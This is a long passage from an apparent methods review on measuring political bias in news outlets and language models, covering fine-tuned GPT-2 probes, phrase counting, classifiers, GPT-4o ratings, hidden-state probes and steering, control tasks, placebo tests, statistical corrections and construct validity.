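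### Writing whole sentences

A left-to-right model can continue a sentence with any number of words, which removes the limit of one token per blank. In *COMMUNITYLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned one copy of GPT-2 on 4.76 million tweets by Republicans and another on the same number by Democrats. They inferred each user's party from the politicians the user followed. After "Dr. Fauci is a", the Democratic model's most probable word was "hero", at 10.4 per cent. The Republican model's most probable word was "liar", at 3.0 per cent, but "hero" came third, at 2.1 per cent.

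Jiang and colleagues turned such differences into scores by having each model write 1,000 continuations about a person or group. A sentiment classifier marked each one as negative (-1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the average became that party's score. They compared the scores with a survey from April 2020, in which 3,080 US adults rated 30 people and groups from 0 to 100. For each of the 30, they used the scores to predict which party's supporters gave the higher average rating. All the tweets came from before the survey. This check is stronger than the one in the Indian election study because it covers 30 separate comparisons and the tweets and survey come from nearly the same time.

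The main rival was a keyword search, which finds each party's real tweets about a person or group and averages their sentiment.

| Method | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is the" | 97.33% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is" | 96.00% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X is a" | 91.33% |
| Fine-tuned GPT-2, "X" | 84.67% |
| Keyword search by surname | 93.33% |
| Keyword search by full name | 86.67% |
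| Always answering "Democrats" | 70.00% |

Each of the 30 items is worth 3.33 percentage points of accuracy. The GPT-2 figures are averages of five runs. The best template got 29.2 items right on average, and the surname search got 28. The search got "illegal immigrants" and "big business" wrong. GPT-2 got "White people" wrong, for whom the two parties' ratings differed by only 5.9 points, the second-smallest gap in the survey.

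The choice of template mattered more than whether GPT-2 or the search was used. The four templates average 92.3 per cent, slightly less than the surname search, and Jiang and colleagues identified the best template from its results on the same 30 items. The search has a similar weakness, since it got two fewer items right with full names than with surnames. Jiang and colleagues think GPT-2 has an advantage here, because a model can learn that "Biden" and "Joe Biden" are the same person.

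With the best template, 65 per cent of the Republican model's continuations and 70 per cent of the Democratic model's appeared in the training tweets. Jiang and colleagues linked this to greedy decoding, in which a model always picks the most probable next token. But greedy decoding would produce the same continuation all 1,000 times, and the paper elsewhere describes random sampling. It is therefore unclear which setting produced the copies. Some short sentences will also match a tweet by coincidence. Still, a model that mostly repeats tweets works much like a search for tweets, which may be why the two methods perform so similarly.

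They also share errors that come from the text itself. Both partisan models and the search ranked Andrew Yang, a Democratic presidential candidate, near the top of 16 public figures. Jiang and colleagues think this reflects who uses Twitter, and a better model would not correct it.

### Counting phrases

D’Alonzo and Tegmark (2021), in *Machine-Learning media bias*, mapped about a hundred news outlets without a language model. They removed direct quotations from the articles, sorted the articles by topic, and counted how often each outlet used each phrase. In 779,174 articles on the chosen topics, they modelled the expected count of phrase i in outlet j as

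expected count = Σ w(k) × U(i, k) × V(j, k), where the sum runs over a few components k.

In this sum, U(i, k) is phrase i's position on component k, V(j, k) is outlet j's position, and w(k) is the component's weight. They also tried the exponential of the sum and kept whichever version fitted better. The first component mostly reflects how common each phrase is and how much each outlet publishes. The next two place every phrase and outlet on a map.

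For articles about Black Lives Matter, the horizontal axis of this map had "demonstrators" on one side and "rioters" on the other. PJ Media, a conservative site, used "riots" 0.97 times per article, and the *New York Times* used it 0.02 times. The axis also separated almost all the outlets that AllSides rates as left-leaning from those it rates as right-leaning. D'Alonzo and Tegmark call the overall agreement fairly good but give no correlation with the ratings. An outlet's placement for Black Lives Matter correlated at 0.90 with its placement for abortion, so the method detects something that persists across topics.

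For military spending, the main division was different. CNN appeared next to Fox News and the conservative *National Review*, far from outlets that distrust both government and big business and write about the "military industrial complex". A single left-right score would not show this division.

House style is less of a problem here than in Guo and colleagues' automatic templates, because D'Alonzo and Tegmark screened their phrases. A program dropped any phrase with more than 90 per cent of its uses in one outlet, such as "Squawk Box", the name of a CNBC programme. The researchers then checked the 1,000 most informative remaining phrases on each topic by hand and discarded vague or irrelevant ones. This makes the map easier to interpret, but it also means their judgement helped to shape it.

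Phrase counts do not distinguish approval from criticism. *Jacobin*, a socialist magazine, appeared on the right of D'Alonzo and Tegmark's map because it often uses the word "socialism", as conservative outlets do when they attack it. Breitbart writes "defund the police" more often than Fox News, presumably to mock the slogan, and this moved it towards the left. A masked probe could do better, because "Socialism is [blank]" should produce different words for *Jacobin* and Breitbart even if both use "socialism" equally often. D'Alonzo and Tegmark did not test this.

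### Classifying and rating coverage

A classifier can take a whole passage into account. Boxell and colleagues trained a RoBERTa classifier to estimate, from roughly the first 500 words of an article, whether a Republican or a Democrat shared it. On articles held back from training, its balanced accuracy was 82 per cent and its AUC was 0.90. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen article shared by a Republican gets a more Republican score than one shared by a Democrat, so 0.5 is chance.

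Politicians may share articles for many reasons, including to complain about them, so comparing the scores with human readers' ratings is the more important check. The classifier's scores had a higher rank correlation with these ratings than the scores from two simpler methods trained on the same articles, one of which was based on phrases. When the researchers split the articles into a more liberal half and a more conservative half, the classifier put more than 70 per cent of the clearly partisan ones in the correct half, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing.

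Boxell and colleagues also tested whether the classifier had merely learned to recognise outlets, a test that the masked outlet rankings lacked. Most of its accuracy carried over to unfamiliar outlets. Balanced accuracy averaged 76.9 per cent when the classifier was trained on some outlets and tested on others, against 83.1 per cent when the same outlets could appear in both sets, and the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.139).

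They then scored nine million articles from 279 newspapers and followed journalists who changed employer. On average, a journalist's slant moved 77 per cent of the way from the old outlet's average to the new one's, and most of the change came with the first article. Editors and new assignments could cause such a jump, but part of it could come from copy-editing if the classifier still responds somewhat to house style.

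Haider and colleagues had GPT-4o, a large language model from OpenAI, write an analysis of each article and then rate its political lean from -5 (Democratic) to 5 (Republican), without training a model themselves. As a check, three doctoral students in communication rated 50 of the articles. The students' ratings correlated with one another at 0.756 on average, and GPT-4o's correlated with theirs at 0.800. Both correlations are probably higher than they would be for a random selection, because the team chose articles from across the whole range of lean and tone, but comparing the two is still fair. GPT-4o's average ratings for publishers also closely matched two earlier outlet rankings, with R² values of 0.946 and 0.976.

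Despite these results, Haider and colleagues do not assign "bias scores", because that would require knowing what an unbiased article would have said. Even lean depends partly on the topic. The *Wall Street Journal* ranked as the most neutral of ten publishers, probably because it publishes a lot of business news. GPT-4o also tended to rate articles that support social justice movements as Democratic, even when they neither endorsed nor criticised a party.

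The most informative comparison of methods comes from *Asymmetric rhetorical strategies drive partisanship in television news*. GPT-4o rated 86,131 segments of about 800 words each, and the researchers trained a smaller neural network on these ratings so that it could score the remaining 3.4 million. Three research assistants rated 250 segments, which allowed the team to test four methods on the same material:

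| Method | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.92 |
| Network trained on GPT-4o's ratings | 0.923 |
| Method based on how easily word choice reveals a speaker's party | 0.819 |
| Word pairs learned from speeches in Congress | 0.225 |

GPT-4o's ratings agreed about as well on segments broadcast after its training data ended (0.94) as on earlier ones (0.92), so it was not just repeating commentary on familiar broadcasts. The word-pair method worked well on speeches in Congress (0.85) but transferred badly to television.

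The amount of text scored may explain why the figure of 0.225 is so much lower than the correlation of 0.80 between congressional terms and the AllSides ratings of 48 outlets. Each outlet's score used a whole year of its articles, while a television segment lasts about five minutes and may contain few of the terms. Averaging also helped the neural network, whose correlation with GPT-4o's ratings rose from 0.896 for single segments to 0.976 for whole episodes. Counting partisan terms may therefore be good enough for ranking outlets but far too crude for judging one broadcast.

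If the scores are roughly normally distributed, a correlation of 0.923 corresponds to a Kendall's tau of about 0.75, with 87 per cent of pairs in the same order. For the masked probe and its five student raters, the figure was 71 or 72 per cent. The tasks differed, since one set of raters judged lean and the other similarity of framing. But the gap is large, and the television study also has far more human-rated items.

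A model and human raters may agree because they share a political bias. The television researchers acknowledge that their assistants might lean the same way as GPT-4o. But four other models found the same differences between the stations, including Grok, which earlier studies had described as conservative. This makes the comparisons between stations more credible, though it doesn't establish which point on the scale is neutral.

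### Reading a model's hidden states

Researchers can also look inside a model instead of at its output. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which every layer of the model updates. To train a linear hidden-state probe, a researcher runs labelled texts through the model and saves the hidden state h from one layer. The researcher then fits a list of weights w and a constant b so that the following probability is high for Republican texts and low for Democratic ones:

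P(Republican) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(w · h + b)))

The expression w · h multiplies each number in the hidden state by its weight and adds up the results. This training changes only w and b, not the language model. The weights define a direction, and a text's score indicates how far its hidden state lies along it.

Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, trained such probes on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probes used the hidden state at the last token of each tweet in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open model from Meta with 32 layers. The AUC was between 0.53 and 0.70 in the first few layers and had passed 0.92 by layer 14. At layer 18, it was 0.935 on held-out tweets. When Tam asked the model directly which party a tweet's author belonged to, it was right 64.4 per cent of the time.

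AUC measures how well scores rank tweets, while accuracy is the share of correct answers, so the two numbers can't be compared directly. If each party's scores followed a normal curve of equal width, and the parties had equal numbers of tweets, an AUC of 0.935 would correspond to an accuracy of about 86 per cent, which leaves a gap of roughly 20 points. Tam takes this gap as a sign that the model encodes more partisan information than its answers show. But the probe was trained on more than 150,000 labelled tweets, while the model had to answer without any such training. A classifier trained on the words of the same tweets would show how much of the gap comes from the labels, but the paper doesn't include this comparison.

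The probe may also have learned to recognise individual members of Congress. Republican senator Rand Paul tweets "Happy Festivus" every December, which Tam cites as an example of a tweet without a partisan signal. But if one year's greeting is in the training data and another year's is in the test data, the greeting alone is enough to identify the test tweet as Republican. Keeping all of a member's tweets on the same side of the split would prevent this, but Tam does not report doing so.

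### Did the probe find the answer or learn it?

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, pointed out that a powerful enough probe can learn almost any task from a hidden state that preserves the words of the text. They tested probes that predict parts of speech from ELMo, a language model slightly older than BERT. For a control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them word by word. They defined

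selectivity = accuracy on the real task - accuracy on the control task

A linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on the real task and 71.2 on the control task, a difference (or selectivity) of 26.0 points. A probe with an extra layer scored 97.3 and 92.8, a selectivity of only 4.5. The second probe can memorise random labels almost as well as it learns real ones, so its high score on the real task is weak evidence of how ELMo represents grammar. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still presents control tasks as a baseline for such probes.

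For the congressional tweets, a similar control would assign each member a random party and label all of that member's tweets with it. A probe that predicted these random parties well on new tweets by the same members would have learned to recognise authors. Shuffling the labels tweet by tweet would not reveal this, because it breaks the link between author and label.

*Nationality encoding in language model hidden states* (2026) is an example of fuller reporting. Its probe identified the persona's nationality in academic text with an accuracy of 0.968, compared with 0.499 after shuffling the labels. The paper also reports an accuracy of only 0.371 for predicting nationality from the visible text alone. That is lower than the result with shuffled labels, so this baseline may have been too weak to be a useful comparison.

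Control tasks also have a weakness. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that learned random parts of speech with 74.48 per cent accuracy, although other tests suggested that it had little capacity to learn a task by itself. The researchers questioned whether success on random labels comes only from the probe. A hidden state that identifies each word clearly also makes random labels easier to learn. Low selectivity is therefore a reason for caution, but it doesn't prove that the hidden state lacks the real information.

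### Information the model may not use

Even a probe that passes every control shows only that the hidden state contains the information, not that the model uses it when it writes. To test whether it does, Tam pushed the hidden state at layer 18 along the probe's direction while the model continued 150 prompts. The prompt "Medicare for All would" led to praise for a "more equitable and effective" system after a push to the left, and to "a nightmare for taxpayers" after a push to the right. Gurgurov and colleagues ran a similar test on attention heads, which combine information from different tokens. The best head in the same Llama model predicted political leaning with an accuracy of 0.90, and pushing on selected heads moved the model's Political Compass answers in the intended direction for all 11 wordings of the prompt.

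These experiments are good evidence that the directions can affect the output, but weaker evidence about ordinary use, because Tam pushed the hidden state by 15 to 30 per cent of its size. Some results were also unexpected. For the prompt "Repealing Obamacare would", the model generated arguments against repeal whichever way Tam pushed.

Removing the direction altogether did not reliably make the output neutral. After the removal, the model completed "Medicare for All would" with "a step back for patient care". One explanation Tam offers is that the model stores partisan information in several directions. For the same reason, even if removing a direction changed nothing, that would not prove that the model doesn't use the information. *Refit the Probe* (2026) argues more generally that removing a single direction does not test whether a model needs it.

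*The Neutral Mask* (Tam, 2026) compared this model with its base version, from before Meta trained it to follow instructions. The base model often wrote as a partisan. For example, it continued a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The instruction-tuned model gave balanced descriptions, but its average score along the partisan direction on 84 prompts was 0.169, compared with 0.080 for the average Republican tweet. Taken literally, these scores would mean that the model's hidden states were more Republican when it gave balanced answers than they were for the average Republican tweet.

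Tam found no policy content behind this score. About two thirds of it was a constant that reflected the average congressional tweet. The feature that contributed most was a formal style with numbered points and cited sources, which was more common among Republicans in the tweets Tam inspected. Scores from hidden-state probes can therefore reflect style rather than politics, as can comparisons of news outlets. Tam also warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, because the probe learned its direction from the other model.

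In a further test on 12 prompts, Tam pushed both models along directions associated with specific political content. The base model's text changed, in one case calling federal diversity programmes "a joke", while the instruction-tuned model's text remained balanced. The hidden states moved by the same amount along the partisan direction in both models, so neither model's output could be predicted from the score alone.

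### When a masked probe is still worth using

A large language model checked against human coders is the better choice for rating the lean of articles or broadcasts. Counting phrases is a cheaper way to place outlets between the two parties, and stronger evidence supports it. Hidden-state probes are suited to studying the inside of a model but offer little help in comparing newspapers.

A masked probe is most useful for exploring how sources differ in their use of particular words. The researcher needs no labelled articles and does not have to decide in advance what the difference will be. For example, the Tamil Nadu model predicted "water" as a problem for Chennai without anyone having listed it as a possible answer. The predictions also come directly from the model, without a second classifier that could learn the task by itself. When a predicted word is surprising, the researcher can search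 for it in the original text and read the sentences around it. Phrase counts can provide similar leads, but a masked model can also handle wordings that are too rare to count.

The small size of these models also helps. BERT's smaller version has about one seventieth as many parameters as the Llama model in Tam's studies and can run on an ordinary computer, so researchers can keep private or licensed text in-house. Larger open models also allow this, but they need much more powerful hardware.

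Masked probes are also easy to repeat. With the same saved weights and software, a template produces the same probabilities every time, apart from small rounding differences. When Haider and colleagues used GPT-4o to rate 50 articles five times, 35 articles received the same lean rating in every run, and most of the rest varied by no more than a point. The greater risk with a hosted model such as GPT-4o is that the company changes or withdraws it, after which nobody can repeat the study. Fine-tuning a masked model again with a different seed can change its probabilities, so researchers need to publish the fine-tuned weights, templates and code for others to reproduce their results.

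## What must be checked before a result supports a claim of bias?

Other researchers can use the published weights and templates to repeat a probe exactly, but they will also repeat its mistakes. How much checking a result needs depends on the claim. Calling a newspaper unfair is a judgement on people's work, not just a statement about software, so it requires all the evidence needed to show that two models' predictions differ and a good deal more.

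### Biased relative to what?

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, distinguish a construct, an abstraction that nobody can observe directly, from the numbers researchers use to represent it. One example is a commercial score used in the US justice system to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its makers define reoffending as a new arrest within two years, although police arrest some innocent people and miss many crimes. Political bias is also a construct, and an association score is one way to quantify it.

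People also disagree about what some constructs mean. Jacobs and Wallach call fairness "essentially contested" and argue that disputes about which formula to use are often disputes about values. They expect researchers only to state which understanding they have adopted, not to settle these disputes.

For a probe, that means writing down the comparison before running it. For example: "In news reports from 2025, outlet X's model favours 'honest' over 'corrupt' more strongly for Democratic senators than for Republican ones, and this difference is larger than in outlet Y's model." As a formula:

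gap = [score X(Democrats) - score X(Republicans)] - [score Y(Democrats) - score Y(Republicans)]

Suppose the mean log ratio of "honest" to "corrupt" is 0.90 for Democrats and 0.40 for Republicans with outlet X's model, and 0.80 and 0.60 with outlet Y's. The difference between the parties is 0.50 for X and 0.20 for Y, so the gap between the outlets is 0.30. Subtracting within each outlet removes its general tone, and subtracting between outlets removes whatever both report in the same way, such as a real scandal among Republicans.

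A gap of zero would mean only that X treats the parties the same way Y does, and both could be unfair. A positive gap doesn't show whether X is too kind to Democrats or Y is too kind to Republicans. Determining that requires a standard outside the two outlets. Haider and colleagues avoid bias scores because they lack such a standard, but they make an exception for topics with objective data, such as published economic indicators. For instance, a researcher could check whether an outlet's reports on unemployment are more negative under one party's presidents when the unemployment rate is the same.

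### Is the difference larger than chance?

Jacobs and Wallach describe a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience whom a statistical model rated at 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. His teaching can hardly have changed that much, so the score is too unreliable to support even a modest claim.

Suppose the gap of 0.30 is an average over templates, and the gaps from individual templates have a standard deviation of 0.60. The standard error is then 0.27 for five templates and 0.13 for twenty. With twenty, the gap is more than two standard errors from zero, and the result looks convincing.

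That calculation leaves out chance in training. Suppose the gap also has a standard deviation of 0.25 between repetitions in which the researcher fine-tunes both outlets' models again with new seeds. With T templates and R training runs, the standard error is

√(0.60² / T + 0.25² / R)

| Templates | Training runs | Standard error | Approximate 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Variation ignored | 0.27 | -0.23 to 0.83 |
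| 20 | Variation ignored | 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.56 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.28 | -0.26 to 0.86 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.16 | -0.01 to 0.61 |
| 40 | 10 | 0.12 | 0.06 to 0.54 |

With a single run, the standard error would still be at least 0.25 even with a thousand independent templates, and the researcher could not detect this.

Testing many outlets requires a stricter threshold. Ten outlets form 45 pairs, and five topics make 225 comparisons. If no outlets differed, about 11 of these would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so a gap would have to lie about 3.7 standard errors from zero. With a standard error of 0.12, that is about 0.44, and the gap of 0.30 would fail. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict. It limits the expected share of false findings among those reported, which suits a search for leads to follow up.

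These corrections work only if the researcher counts every test, including templates that were dropped because they looked unpromising. Fixing the plan in advance removes the temptation to leave any out. In *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage*, Abdullah X (2026) studied how language models treat upper-class Chilean surnames. He developed his hypothesis in an exploratory round of 5,180 prompts, then froze the surnames, prompts, models and analysis before the main round and kept the two sets of results apart. A researcher probing political text could do the same by publishing a dated list of templates before fine-tuning on any outlet.

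The plan should also state how large a gap must be to matter. Otherwise, a researcher with five templates and one training run could find no significant difference and declare two outlets equally fair. If gaps under 0.20 count as trivial, a claim of no difference requires an interval wholly between -0.20 and 0.20, and none of the intervals in the table is close to meeting that requirement.

### Placebo tests

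A difference can be larger than chance would produce and still have nothing to do with politics. A placebo test checks for this by repeating the measurement with the supposed cause removed and seeing how much of the effect remains.

The imaginary outlets described earlier are one such placebo, because shuffling the outlet labels removes any editorial line. The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. With 20 shuffles, the lowest possible p-value is 1/21, or 0.048, reached when the real result is more extreme than all the shuffled ones. Meeting a Bonferroni threshold for 45 pairs would take 899 shuffles, each with its own set of fine-tuned models. Testing one overall figure, such as the average distance between outlets, takes much less computation, and individual pairs then need examining only if that figure is unusual compared with the shuffled results.

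A test with politically neutral entities requires no retraining. A researcher could take 40 golfers whom both outlets mention, randomly divide them into two pretend parties, calculate the gap, and repeat this a thousand times with the same models. If 200 of the divisions produce a gap of 0.30 or more, the political result is unremarkable. But golfers seldom face corruption charges, so their scores may vary less than politicians' do. Shuffling the party labels among the senators is therefore a stricter test.

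The neutral names should resemble the political ones in everything but politics. Upper-class surnames in Chile tend to be rare, so Abdullah X compared them with common surnames and also with rare ones of no particular status. When asked to guess the prestige of a person's university and the type of school they had attended, all eight models gave high-status answers more often for the upper-class names than for the other rare names, so rarity alone cannot explain the association. In a political probe, the politicians may range in fame from a first-term senator to a party leader, and the neutral names should cover the same range.

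Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, tested a third kind of placebo, an arbitrary edit to the prompt. They had a language model answer 919 medical questions, then swapped the patient's gender in each. The model changed its answer in 14.9 per cent of cases. When they instead reworded one sentence, it changed its answer in 14.1 per cent, a statistically indistinguishable rate. The first figure therefore does not by itself show that the model treats men and women differently.

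The placebo has to change as much text as the real edit. In another experiment, Yang and colleagues reworded 100 patient descriptions, and as the reworded share of the text rose from 5 to 60 per cent, the share of changed answers about whether patients could manage at home rose from 6 to 14 per cent. A heavily reworded placebo would therefore make a one-word swap look harmless, and a very lightly reworded one could make a long edit look important.

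One reanalysis used matched rewordings to retest a study that had reported effects of gender and writing style on medical advice. It ran 120 tests, covering four kinds of edit, three questions, five measures and two models. Only five remained significant, all for colourful language in the smaller model. Neither swapping nor removing gender had a detectable effect. Repeating the unchanged prompt was too weak a control, because 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model showed effects larger than the variation between repeated answers, but 12 of those 14 effects were no larger than the effect of rewording.

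A test this strict might miss real effects, so Yang and colleagues also ran it on cases where they knew the answer. When they swapped the patient's gender and asked "Is this patient male?", the models changed their answers in 87 and 96 per cent of cases, far more than after rewording. When they instead raised the patient's age by one year and asked the same question, four of the five measures showed no effect in the smaller model, and the fifth was borderline. Political probes can include similar checks. For example, swapping "Democratic" for "Republican" should strongly change the prediction in "The [party] senator belongs to the party of [blank]", with "Biden" and "Trump" as the possible answers.

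Counting changed answers can also hide a consistent shift in one direction. Yang and colleagues asked two models whether short biographies described professors or nurses. For the larger model, swapping gender changed only 0.7 percentage points more answers than rewording did. But changing the subject from a man to a woman lowered the log-odds of "professor" by about 0.5, which cuts the odds by nearly 40 per cent. Unlike rewording, which moves answers in all directions, a bias moves them mostly one way, so a political probe should compare signed gaps, such as the 0.30 above, as well as the amount of change.

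A result that fails a placebo test may still reflect bias. Yang and colleagues point out that a rewording can alter the meaning, which makes the placebo too strong, and that their medical data sets were small. Altered meaning is a serious problem in a masked probe, because a template such as "The Democratic senator is [blank]" has so few words that any edit changes a large part of it. Changing "The" to "That" is a fair placebo, but it makes the sentence slightly hostile.

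### Does the score measure slant?

Random errors make a measurement unreliable, while systematic errors make it invalid, meaning that it measures something other than what it is meant to measure. *Undesirable Biases in NLP* (2022) notes that the two problems need different fixes. An unreliable measure may be based on a sound idea but need better templates or more training runs. An invalid one may be useless for its stated purpose but work well for another, as when a measure of "framing" actually detects house style well.

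Jacobs and Wallach treat construct validity as a matter of degree and divide it into several kinds of evidence. One is content validity, the extent to which a measure covers the whole construct. For example, income alone is a poor measure of social and economic status because it would rank a wealthy artist with few sales too low. Similarly, a probe that uses only "honest" and "corrupt" leaves out competence, patriotism and everything that depends on which stories an outlet runs. Researchers must either add to the word lists or limit their claim to "portrayal of honesty".

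Test items can also lack content validity. According to Kohankhaki and colleagues, a 2021 review by Blodgett and colleagues found poor definitions, misaligned comparisons and logical failures in four well-known sets of sentences for measuring stereotypes. A political pair with this kind of fault would be "Democrats raise taxes" and "Republicans hate the poor". The sentences differ in party, topic and tone, so a model's preference for one of them can't be attributed to party alone.

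Convergent validity means agreement with other measures of the same construct. If the probe places X to the left of Y, human coders and a count of partisan phrases should usually do so too. Jacobs and Wallach warn that agreement with measures nobody has validated gives a false sense of security. Two scores for the risk of reoffending can agree because both rely on arrest data. A masked probe and a source classifier may likewise agree because both respond to house style.

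A score has discriminant validity if it does not correlate with things it should be unrelated to. One US healthcare model selected patients for extra help by predicting their future costs, and only 18 per cent of those selected were Black. Researchers would have expected a higher share, given the country's health disparities. Black patients had cost less in the past than equally sick white patients because they had less access to care. For an outlet probe, a similar investigation would be needed if the distances between outlets correlated strongly with a variable such as the amount of training text, the mix of topics or the share of the text in quotation marks.

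Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, show how easily such variables can take over a distance. If a text's representation consists of a part for the construct and a separate part for everything else, the squared distance between two texts is a sum:

distance² = (difference in construct)² + (difference in everything else)²

If two outlets differ by 1 in slant and by 3 in style, the squared distance between them is 10, and style accounts for 90 per cent of it. Real representations do not separate slant from style this neatly. Li and colleagues prove, for a standard model of how texts arise, that rotating the hidden factors can mix slant with style and still explain the texts equally well. More text does not help, because every rotation would explain it equally well too. To separate the two, the researcher has to supply outside information, such as labels or a controlled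 comparison.

One such comparison is to rewrite each text to remove the construct being measured but keep the topic, then subtract the rewritten text's score from the original's. For news, a large language model could rewrite both outlets' articles in neutral prose. If the probe measures the same distance after fine-tuning on the rewritten articles, the distance came from the choice of stories or facts, or from slant that the rewriting missed, and not from the original wording.

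A score has predictive validity if it predicts something related that was not used to calculate it. Researchers could test an outlet's gap against its election endorsements, or against ratings of its articles from the following month by readers who have not seen the outlet's name. Li and colleagues also recommend starting with documents whose position everyone agrees on, including some borderline ones. Press releases from the two parties would work well. If a probe cannot identify which party's releases are more favorable to Democrats, it should not be used to rank newspapers.

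### Do measures of bias agree with one another?

Convergent and predictive validity have seldom been tested for political probes, but research on gender bias gives reason for caution. Delobelle and colleagues drew 20 random sets of professions and scored BERT's gender bias for each set with several supposedly neutral templates. If the templates measured the same thing, sets that scored high with one should have scored high with the others. But whether "There is the [word]" and "The [word] is there" agreed depended on a technical choice that few readers would notice. Their scores had a correlation of -0.07 when computed from BERT's representation of the whole sentence, and 0.86 when computed from its representation of the word alone.

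Delobelle and colleagues then compared different bias measures across five models and found correlations from -0.80 to 0.94. Some of the negative values don't indicate disagreement, because a higher score means more bias on some measures and less on others. Five models are also very few for estimating a correlation. One of the internal measures did correlate with bias in a practical task, predicting people's professions from their biographies. They recommend combining several internal measures with tests of bias in practical tasks.

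Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, studied a larger sample of hundreds of trained models, but used older word embeddings instead of BERT. They increased or reduced the bias in the embeddings, measured the change with Caliskan and colleagues' association test, and used the embeddings to build systems that detect hate speech or work out whom a pronoun refers to. The association scores did not correlate consistently with the systems' bias across tasks and languages. The choice of embedding method could also reverse the direction of the bias. Among systems trained on the same English tweets to detect hate speech, those using one method were 10 points more precise for attacks on men than for attacks on women, while those using the other were 4 points less precise.

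Part of the disagreement came from measuring different things. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis with association scores that used the words from each practical test. The correlations became moderate to high for pronouns but remained weak or absent for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) re-examined a strong correlation between internal and practical bias that earlier researchers had found using one data set for both. With internal bias measured on different data, r² fell to 0.025, so one measure explained 2.5 per cent of the variation in the other. Agreement between two measures is therefore weaker evidence when they share words or sentences.

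Current models show the same gap between association and behaviour. Abdullah X measured what the eight models associated with Chilean surnames, then had them score invented applicants whose files were identical except for the name. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, rating upper-class surnames 62 points higher than common ones for high status on a 100-point scale, but its scores for the applicants hardly differed. For five of the models, the applicants' scores were close enough to count as equivalent under the margin he had set in advance.

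Across all eight models, the correlation between association and treatment was 0.20. With so few models, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about -0.59 to 0.79, so the correlation alone is weak evidence, and the Gemini result is more informative. The main test gave the models explicit weights for scoring each file, which left little room for a surname to affect the score, but removing the weights did not produce a clear advantage for upper-class names either.

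Anyone who claims that a model will treat Republicans worse must therefore test this directly, for example by having the model summarise the same speech under different names. A claim about a newspaper's text doesn't need this step. Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues still call association tests good descriptive measures of human texts, although their experiments didn't examine that use.

### What can serve as the truth?

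Human coders who don't know the source provide the most direct standard. Budak, Goel and Rao (2016), in *Fair and Balanced?*, recruited 749 online judges to rate 10,502 political articles that 15 US outlets had published in 2013. Two judges read each article, and only one of them saw the outlet's name. Both rated how positive or negative it was towards each party, and the researchers combined the ratings into a score from -1 (left) to 1 (right).

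The two judges agreed 81 per cent of the time, but much of this agreement could be due to chance because most articles were neutral. In the *New York Times*, about 70 per cent of news reports were neutral, 20 per cent leaned left and 10 per cent leaned right. If agreement means choosing the same category, two people guessing in those proportions would agree on 54 per cent of articles. More reassuringly, the ratings did not correlate with the judges' own politics, and seeing the outlet's name made little difference.

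The outlets ranked in roughly the expected order, but the differences between them were small. The *New York Times* averaged -0.05 and Fox News 0.11, a difference of 0.16 on a scale where one step, such as from neutral to somewhat positive, is 0.5. A probe could reproduce this order perfectly without supporting the claim that either outlet is heavily slanted. The kind of article mattered more. Fox News averaged 0.28 in opinion pieces and 0.03 in news reports, so mixing the two in a probe could make a large opinion section look like slanted reporting. These figures describe 2013 and may no longer hold.

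To check a probe this way, coders would read passages about the senators with the outlet's name removed and rate how honest each senator appears. They could also mark whether each accusation comes from the reporter or a quoted opponent, which the probe cannot do. If the coders find the same gap between X and Y, and it remains when only the reporters' own words are counted, the case for slant is strong.

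Surveys can test claims about an audience if they poll the people the claims describe. A survey that tests whether the model describes Fox News commenters correctly should poll those commenters rather than the whole country. Finding out whether the commenters are typical of Fox News viewers would also require comparing them with other viewers.

Outlet ratings are a convenient check on a probe, but they may reflect more than an outlet's reporting. Rating organisations judge an outlet as a whole and, as Haider and colleagues note, may take into account the political alignment of its owners and pundits. A newspaper with neutral reporting and a famous conservative owner could therefore get a conservative rating, and a probe that disagreed might be right. The validation becomes circular if a researcher picks the version of a probe that best matches the ratings and then cites the match as evidence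 that the probe works. A single rating also cannot show differences between topics. Haider and colleagues found that the *New York Times* leaned left on the environment but was close to neutral on technology. Measures based on audiences are limited too because, as Budak and colleagues explain, even small differences between outlets could divide readers sharply by party. A partisan audience therefore does not prove partisan coverage.

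Researchers can check claims about a model's own politics against real political positions. Chen and Elderson Nosti (2026), in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, compare how models would vote with how parties did vote, and place both on a map based on an expert survey. *Only a Little to the Left* (2025) uses questions from the World Values Survey, with 30 prompt variations for each of eleven models. It reports a considerable left-leaning bias in models trained to follow instructions, but also that the Political Compass exaggerates the bias of some models. Both methods locate a model among real parties or respondents, but they don't establish that the middle of a parliament or a population is the unbiased position.

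### From slant to unfairness

Budak and colleagues' figures for scandals show why the last step needs more than measurement. Scandals involving Democrats made up 4 per cent of political articles in the *New York Times* and almost 10 per cent on Fox News. For scandals involving Republicans, the shares were 4 per cent and 1.5 per cent. The two outlets clearly selected different stories, but the *Times*'s equal shares are fair only if the parties had equally many scandals of equal weight that year. If one party had more, the *Times*'s coverage was slanted. Deciding which outlet was fairer would require a list of the scandals, some way of judging their seriousness, and agreement that coverage should be proportional to it.

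A researcher who wants to call an outlet unfair has to argue openly for a standard of fairness, so that others can reject the standard without disputing the measurements.

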